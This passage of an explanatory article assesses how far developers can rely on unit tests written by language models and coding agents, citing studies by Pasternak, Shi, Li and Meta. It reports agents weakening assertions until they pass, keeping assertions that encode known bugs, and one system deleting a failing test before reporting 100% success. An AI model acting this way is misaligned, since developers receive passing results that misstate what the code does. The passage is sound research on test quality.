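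Part of the agents' advantage came from writing more tests. Claude Code wrote an average of 219 tests per C++ project, compared with 49 in the human suites. Codex wrote only 31, but its tests still had a higher mutation score than the human tests in C++.

Pasternak and colleagues report the share of tests in the final suites that did not pass, which was 0.17% for Cursor and close to zero for the other two. They do not report how often a build failed. The share of tests that did not pass could miss a suite that never compiled, because none of its tests would have run.

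Line coverage gives a stricter limit on how many suites failed to run. A suite that doesn't run counts as 0%, and Claude Code's suites averaged 92.6%, so at most 7.4% of them failed to run. The same calculation gives a maximum of 8.7% for Cursor and 12.7% for Codex. The real shares are probably much lower, because these maximums assume that all the other suites covered every line, and few suites do.

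The instructions also help explain why so few tests failed. Each agent had to continue until the whole suite passed, so it could correct, simplify or delete failing tests. In one Codex run on a Python geometry library, 16 of 93 tests failed at first, then three, one and zero in the next three test runs.

This process can require far more work than a loop of five rounds. On the largest projects, Claude Code made an average of 136 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, while Codex made 27.

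A build can succeed without compiling every test. Cargo, Rust's build tool, compiles test files directly in the `tests` folder, but it ignores a file such as `tests/unit/parser.rs` unless another test file includes it. An agent could put tests that don't compile there, run the build and see no errors. Pasternak and colleagues warned the agents about this rule when asking them to translate C++ tests into Rust.

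For projects like these, compilation is no longer the main limit once an agent can run the build. The researchers examined 675 Codex runs and found other problems. In 15.3% of the runs, the agent left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped behavior it should have tested. In 55.7%, it never tried to measure coverage, so it had passing tests but no data on which code they missed. A smaller share of runs kept assertions that were wrong or too weak.

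On 41 projects, the researchers then instructed Codex to list all source files first and check coverage at the end. Line coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4%, and the mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%.

However, the conditions favored compilation. Every project already built, and the testing libraries were in place. The C++ projects had no external dependencies, which removed a common source of errors. In several runs, Codex also recognized the library despite the changed names and planned to use what it remembered of the original tests.

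Larger systems may still be harder. In Bekmyradov's experiment on SAP HANA, between 2% and 71% of the test files did not compile after up to ten rounds of repair, depending on the model and the prompt. Those models received error messages but, unlike agents, could not search the code for missing definitions. The projects in the Code Metal study are too small to show how much searching the code would help in a system with 40 million lines.

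## Whether generated tests can be relied on without checking

A developer or a program has to compile and run a generated test to find out whether it works, because reading it is not enough. Both steps take little effort, and coding agents do them without help. Tests that pass but expect the wrong result or check almost nothing are a greater risk.

### The argument from compilation failures

Compilation failures support a simple argument for checking generated tests:

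1. Generated tests often fail to compile in real projects.
2. A benchmark score does not predict how often this will happen in a given project.
3. A test can read well and still not compile.
4. Therefore, the text of a test is not enough reason to rely on it.

Generated tests often fail to compile when a model has only one attempt. Even with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, more than half of the Rust suites in XREPOTEST failed to compile. But few of these failures remain when an agent can run the build, at least in projects of up to 10,000 lines.

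Benchmark averages can be far from the rate in a particular project. Konstantinou and colleagues used the same model and repair loop on two Java libraries and measured rates about 21 percentage points apart. Benchmarks are more useful for ranking models. Le Quang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software problems, tended to write test suites with higher pass rates and coverage.

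A team could instead measure the compilation rate in its own project. If 45 of 50 generated tests compile, the true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. But measuring it requires compiling the tests, which is the check the team hoped to avoid.

The evidence that fluent tests can mislead is less direct, because it comes from models' errors rather than from experiments with readers. An invented name such as `assert.NotError` follows the library's conventions, so only someone who knows the library would notice it. Anyone can check the few names in the divisor test against the source code, but checking the invoice test would mean looking up names in several files, which a compiler does in seconds.

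The argument therefore works for code with many dependencies. It does not show that a person has to do the checking.

### How much a build settles

A test that does not compile cannot run, so the developer loses time but gets no false evidence that the code works.

Coding agents do most of the work of writing and correcting tests. In the trial by Pasternak and colleagues, this took Claude Code an average of 20 minutes and 6.5 million input tokens per project, compared with two minutes and 0.8 million tokens for Codex.

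A compilation failure can still go unnoticed if the build tool ignores the test file, or if another tool deletes tests that do not compile. Comparing the number of tests that ran with the number the model wrote would reveal both problems.

This reply largely succeeds against an argument based on compilation alone. It does not justify relying on every test that compiles, because compiling a test checks its names and types but not whether it tests anything useful.

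### Wrong expected values and missing inputs

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues on complex Java functions, 623 of 14,320 test files (4.4%) compiled but contained an assertion that did not match the function. The researchers also report 15.6%, which is the share of such files among the 3,991 they excluded from further analysis.

Running the tests reveals these failures, but a coverage report may not. Shi and colleagues also treated the original functions as correct, but if a function had a bug, a test that failed on it might have been right.

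They then used a method called BlindSpotEval to look for gaps in the 10,329 files that ran successfully. It reads the test code to see which inputs the tests use, and makes small changes to the function to check whether the tests detect them. The table gives averages over four models and four prompting methods.

| What the tests should do | Share achieved |
|---|---|
| Use both `true` and `false` for a yes-or-no input | 93–94% |
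| Use an empty text or list | 38.8% |
| Use null, Java's value for a missing object | 34.8% |
| Use a negative number | 23.8% |
| Notice if a `catch` block, which handles exceptions, does nothing | 10.0% |
| Notice if the default case of a `switch` does nothing | 31.2% |
| Notice a changed return value | 84.2% |
| Notice a changed exception type | 62.5% |

The last two rows include only code that the tests reached. Assertions on return values were thus fairly strong overall, but weaker for the contents of objects. When Shi and colleagues replaced values inside a returned object with defaults, the tests detected the change in only 53 of 163 cases.

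Tests can execute every branch and still miss a case. Shi and colleagues give the example of a condition that is true if an object is null or empty. A test with an empty string and a test with a non-empty string execute both branches, but neither uses null.

Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. BlindSpotEval requires a null test for every parameter that can hold an object, even if the function was not meant to accept null. It also could not determine 29.3% of the values that the tests passed to the functions, so it may have missed some suitable inputs. Some `catch` blocks may only write to a log, which a test would not normally check.

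GPT-5.4 used null in 33% of the relevant cases when prompted to write tests directly, and in 66% when prompted to first plan which inputs and branches to test. Negative and empty inputs were also rare in tests for 700 simple functions, so complex code does not fully explain why tests omit such inputs.

### Vacuous tests and copied bugs

Pasternak and colleagues looked for vacuous tests by replacing the body of each function with a stub that does nothing useful. A test that still passes is vacuous because it does not depend on what the function does. The table shows the average share of passing tests that were vacuous.

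| Language | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 10.1% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| C++ | 14.5% | 14.8% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| Rust | 15.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| All projects | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The agents wrote tests that assert nothing even though their instructions prohibited it. People wrote such tests about as often, with no statistically significant difference from the average of the three agents.

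The measure may count some useful tests as vacuous. In Python, the stub returns `None`, so a test that correctly expects `None` when a customer does not exist would pass with the stub, even though it checks real behavior.

Wrong expected values that match a bug are harder to find. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 Codex runs. In 75 of them (11.1%), the final test suite kept an assertion that accepted an error or no longer checked what it was meant to.

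In one run, an agent tested a Python geometry library that calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². The agent noted the mistake while reasoning, but its final test still required a circle of radius 2 to have an area of 8π instead of 4π. All 104 tests passed. If a developer later corrects the formula, this test will fail, making it look as if the correction broke something.

In another run, the agent tested a function that calculates the depth of a river. The function had a check that was meant to raise a `ValueError` with a clear message when inputs were missing, and the agent's first test expected this error. But the check did not work, and the function failed later with a `TypeError` when it tried to subtract one missing value from another. The agent changed the test to expect the `TypeError`.

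The 11.1% is a share of runs, and most tests in those runs may have been sound. The figure could also be too low, because an agent can copy a bug without showing in its reasoning that it noticed one.

### Passing tests that miss the code or its faults

A passing test may also check something other than the focal method. In XREPOTEST, 9.7% of the passing suites did not call the focal method directly. The share was 28.3% in Rust, 19.2% in Ruby and 6.1% in Julia, but less than 1% in Go and PHP. Le Quang and colleagues inspected such suites and found calls to mocks, stubs or unrelated public functions.

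Developers often test a private function indirectly, through a public one that calls it. Such a test is still useful if its assertion depends on the private function's result, but searching the test for the function's name cannot show whether it does.

Coding agents can also write many valid tests that miss faults. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues studied this on 165 open-source command-line programs in *TestSuiteBench* (2026). The agents received a detailed description of each program but not its source code. They wrote tests that run the whole program, so these are not unit tests.

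For each program, the researchers made an average of 74 faulty versions, each violating one requirement in the description. In a separate task, the agents wrote the program itself from the same description. The table shows how the agents did with different models.

| Model | Tests that passed on the correct program | Faulty versions detected | Existing tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
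| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

On average, 88% of the tests were valid, but even the best agent missed almost half of the faults. Unclear descriptions do not seem to explain the missed faults. When Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program, the share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, while the share of detected faults rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

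Many tests used too few combinations of inputs. For example, one program can search several files at once, and a faulty version ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's test used only one file, so it missed the fault. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test that asked a program for an Elvish command shell script but checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so the test also passed when the program returned a script for a different shell.

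These faults were deliberately narrow. The typical program has 679 existing tests, and 73% of the faults make only one of their program's tests fail. The scores are therefore not comparable with the mutation scores of 72% to 82% that agents reached in the trial by Pasternak and colleagues, whose faults were general changes such as swapping plus and minus.

### Whether pressure to pass hides failures

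An agent that must make every test pass can weaken or delete a failing test instead of correcting it, leaving a gap in the tests that the results don't show.

In *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) removed one assertion from each of 500 tests from 38 open-source Java projects and had models write a new one. They compared a single attempt with ChatAssert, a tool that returns errors to the model and asks it to repair the assertion.

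In one example, the test adds a connection to a pool and should check that the pool contains one connection. The assertion changed as follows:

| Attempt | Assertion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `assertEquals(1, cm.count("default"))` | Fails |
| 2 | `assertTrue(cm.count("default") > 0)` | Fails |
| 3 | `assertNotNull(cm)` | Passes |

The model had used the wrong name for the pool. The correct assertion was `assertEquals(1, cm.count(poolKey))`. The third attempt passes as long as the connection manager exists, however many connections it holds.

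The next table compares the two methods on all the tests and on those that passed with every method. Fault detection is relative to the original human-written assertions, which would score 100%.

| Measure | Qwen3-Coder-30B, one attempt | Qwen3-Coder-30B, with repair | GPT-5-mini, one attempt | GPT-5-mini, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed | 55.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |
| Fault detection, tests that passed with every method | 92.8% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 86.3% |
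| Fault detection, all tests, with failed tests counted as zero | 50.8% | 59.0% | 54.6% | 61.6% |

Among the tests that passed with every method, ChatAssert's assertions detected fewer faults. The drop looks small partly because many faults crash a test before it reaches the assertion, so even `assertTrue(true)` scored about 40%. Measured above that baseline, ChatAssert's assertions were about a tenth less effective.

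Repair still increased the total number of faults detected, because more tests passed. The results suggest that repair produces more usable tests, but that some of them are weaker than they appear.

ChatAssert also searches for similar examples, so repair may not explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues found that assertions were weaker when they first passed in later rounds, which fits their explanation. But tests that needed more rounds may also have been harder.

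In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), Lee describes more extreme examples, found in 300 reports from an automated system that writes and repairs browser tests for business software. In one case, the system replaced a check that a value equals 5 with one that accepts any number except zero. In another, it deleted a test that it could not repair and then reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed. Lee studied only one system and does not say how often it weakened tests.

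Most of this evidence concerns tests that failed when they ran. A compilation error can often be fixed without changing the assertion, for example by adding an import or correcting a constructor. There is less evidence on how often models remove a check to make a test compile, although the agent in the XREPOTEST trial often avoided difficult PHP code altogether.

Models also write tests that confirm bugs even when no repair loop pushes them to make the tests pass. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests for code with a known bug. On average, only 2.98% of the tests detected the bug by failing on the buggy code and passing on the corrected version. Models that reason before answering tended to write more tests that confirmed the bug. Removing the pressure to pass would therefore not be enough to make expected values reliable.

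### Meta's filters for generated tests

Meta built TestGen-LLM, an early system, on the assumption that most generated tests are unusable. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues describe it in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024). In late 2023, it used two of Meta's own models to add Kotlin tests to existing test classes for Instagram and Facebook. Kotlin is a compiled language related to Java.

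TestGen-LLM applied three filters in order:

1. It discarded tests that did not build.
2. It ran the rest five times and discarded any test that failed at least once. This also removed flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code.
3. It discarded tests that did not execute any new lines of code.

Engineers then reviewed the remaining tests.

The paper's summary states that 75% of the test cases built, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. According to the main text, the tool wrote at least one test that built for 75% of 86 test classes, at least one that passed reliably for 57%, and at least one that increased coverage for 25%. The main text is probably right, because only about 4% of individual attempts during the later deployment passed all three filters. The 75% is therefore not a compilation rate for individual tests.

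Engineers accepted 73% of the improvements that TestGen-LLM recommended. In November 2023, an engineer rejected a test that had passed the tool's filters and executed new code, but contained no assertion, only a comment that someone should add one later. Engineers rejected another test for the same reason in December.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a later Meta tool that starts from faults instead of uncovered lines. ACH adds a fault that existing tests miss, then writes a test to detect it. Applied to 10,795 Kotlin classes, it produced 9,095 faulty versions and 571 tests intended to protect users' privacy. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, but considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

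A test without an assertion could not easily meet ACH's requirement that a test fail when the fault is present. Replacing a coverage filter with this requirement also keeps useful tests that the filter would discard. About half of Meta's tests that detected inserted faults did not execute any new lines (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*).

### Which check catches which failure

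The table applies these checks to faulty tests of the invoice method. It gives the first check that would normally reveal each problem.

| Problem in the test | First check that reveals it | Why earlier checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| It calls `calculateTotal`, which does not exist | Build | |
| It expects 119 euros, but the code correctly returns 120 | First run | All names and types are correct |
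| It depends on an order of customers that changes between runs | Repeated runs | It can pass the first time |
| It creates the service but never calls `totalWithTax` | Coverage of the focal method | It compiles and always passes |
| It calls `totalWithTax` but has no assertion | Mutation testing | It executes every line |
| It expects 121 euros because the code wrongly adds 21% tax | Human review of the expected value | It agrees with the code in every run |

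Coverage helps find code that no test reaches, but it is a poor measure of assertion quality. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) notes that a suite can cover every line without one meaningful assertion. Zhao and colleagues also found that coverage does not reliably indicate whether generated tests detect a bug in the code.

Mutation testing is stricter, but it treats the current code as correct. The test that requires an area of 8π would fail after almost any change to the circle formula, so it could get a high mutation score. It would also fail if the formula were corrected. No automated check in the table can find this mistake, because they all compare the test with the code and not with what the code should do.

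Someone has to compare the expected values in generated tests with a specification or an independent calculation. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that giving the model a written description of the intended behavior helped a little, but people still had to check the expected values.

Checking the assertions by hand can be a lot of work. In the trial by Pasternak and colleagues, Claude Code wrote an average of 543 assertions per project and Codex wrote 154, compared with 217 in the human suites. Automated checks can reduce the number a person has to read, but the expected values in assertions that pass may still be wrong.

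### What rejecting failing tests can lose

TestGen-LLM discarded every test that failed on the current code. Alshahwan and colleagues knew that such a test might have found a bug, but a wrong assertion was more likely, and the tool could not automatically tell which had caused the failure.

The tests that remain can detect later changes but not bugs already present. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls this focus on later changes the "Regression Only Trap" and proposes tests meant to pass on the old version of the code and fail on a proposed change. Such a failure may mean that the change introduced a bug.

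Meta began using this method in September 2025. In its most successful version, a model first describes the purpose of a change and how it could go wrong. The system then adds each possible mistake to the old code, writes a test that detects it, and runs that test on the new code.

Of 811 tests written this way, 52 (6.4%) passed on the old code and failed on the new code. Many such failures are harmless, because a developer may have changed the behavior on purpose. Becker and colleagues therefore used models and fixed rules to remove likely false alarms, which left people with about 70% fewer cases to review.

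In September and October 2025, one team contacted 41 engineers about test failures from its test-writing systems. The team asked only whether the change in behavior was intended, so engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. Eight cases were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Discarding every failing test would have lost all eight warnings.

Keeping every failing test would also be impractical. Becker and colleagues also examined 13,001 tests that failed on new code by chance while another tool was trying to write passing tests. Only 29 of them (0.2%) passed on the old code, and those indicated only possible bugs.

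*A Large-scale Empirical Study on Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2024) measured how many failing tests a developer would have to read to find a bug. With the best model, about one failing test in 135 revealed a bug. Build errors accounted for 69% to 93% of the failing tests, depending on the model. Without these errors, the developer would have had roughly 10 to 42 failing tests to read for each bug. Compilation failures can therefore hide the few failing tests that reveal bugs.

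Tests written by language models can detect many real bugs under favorable conditions. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), generated tests detected 20 of 29 known bugs in Python projects, while general-purpose human tests detected five. The models had added project context, and the study looked at tests written when developers fix a bug, so there was a specific problem to test for.

Meta's method cannot find a bug that was already in the old code, such as the wrong formula for the area of a circle, because each test must pass on that code.
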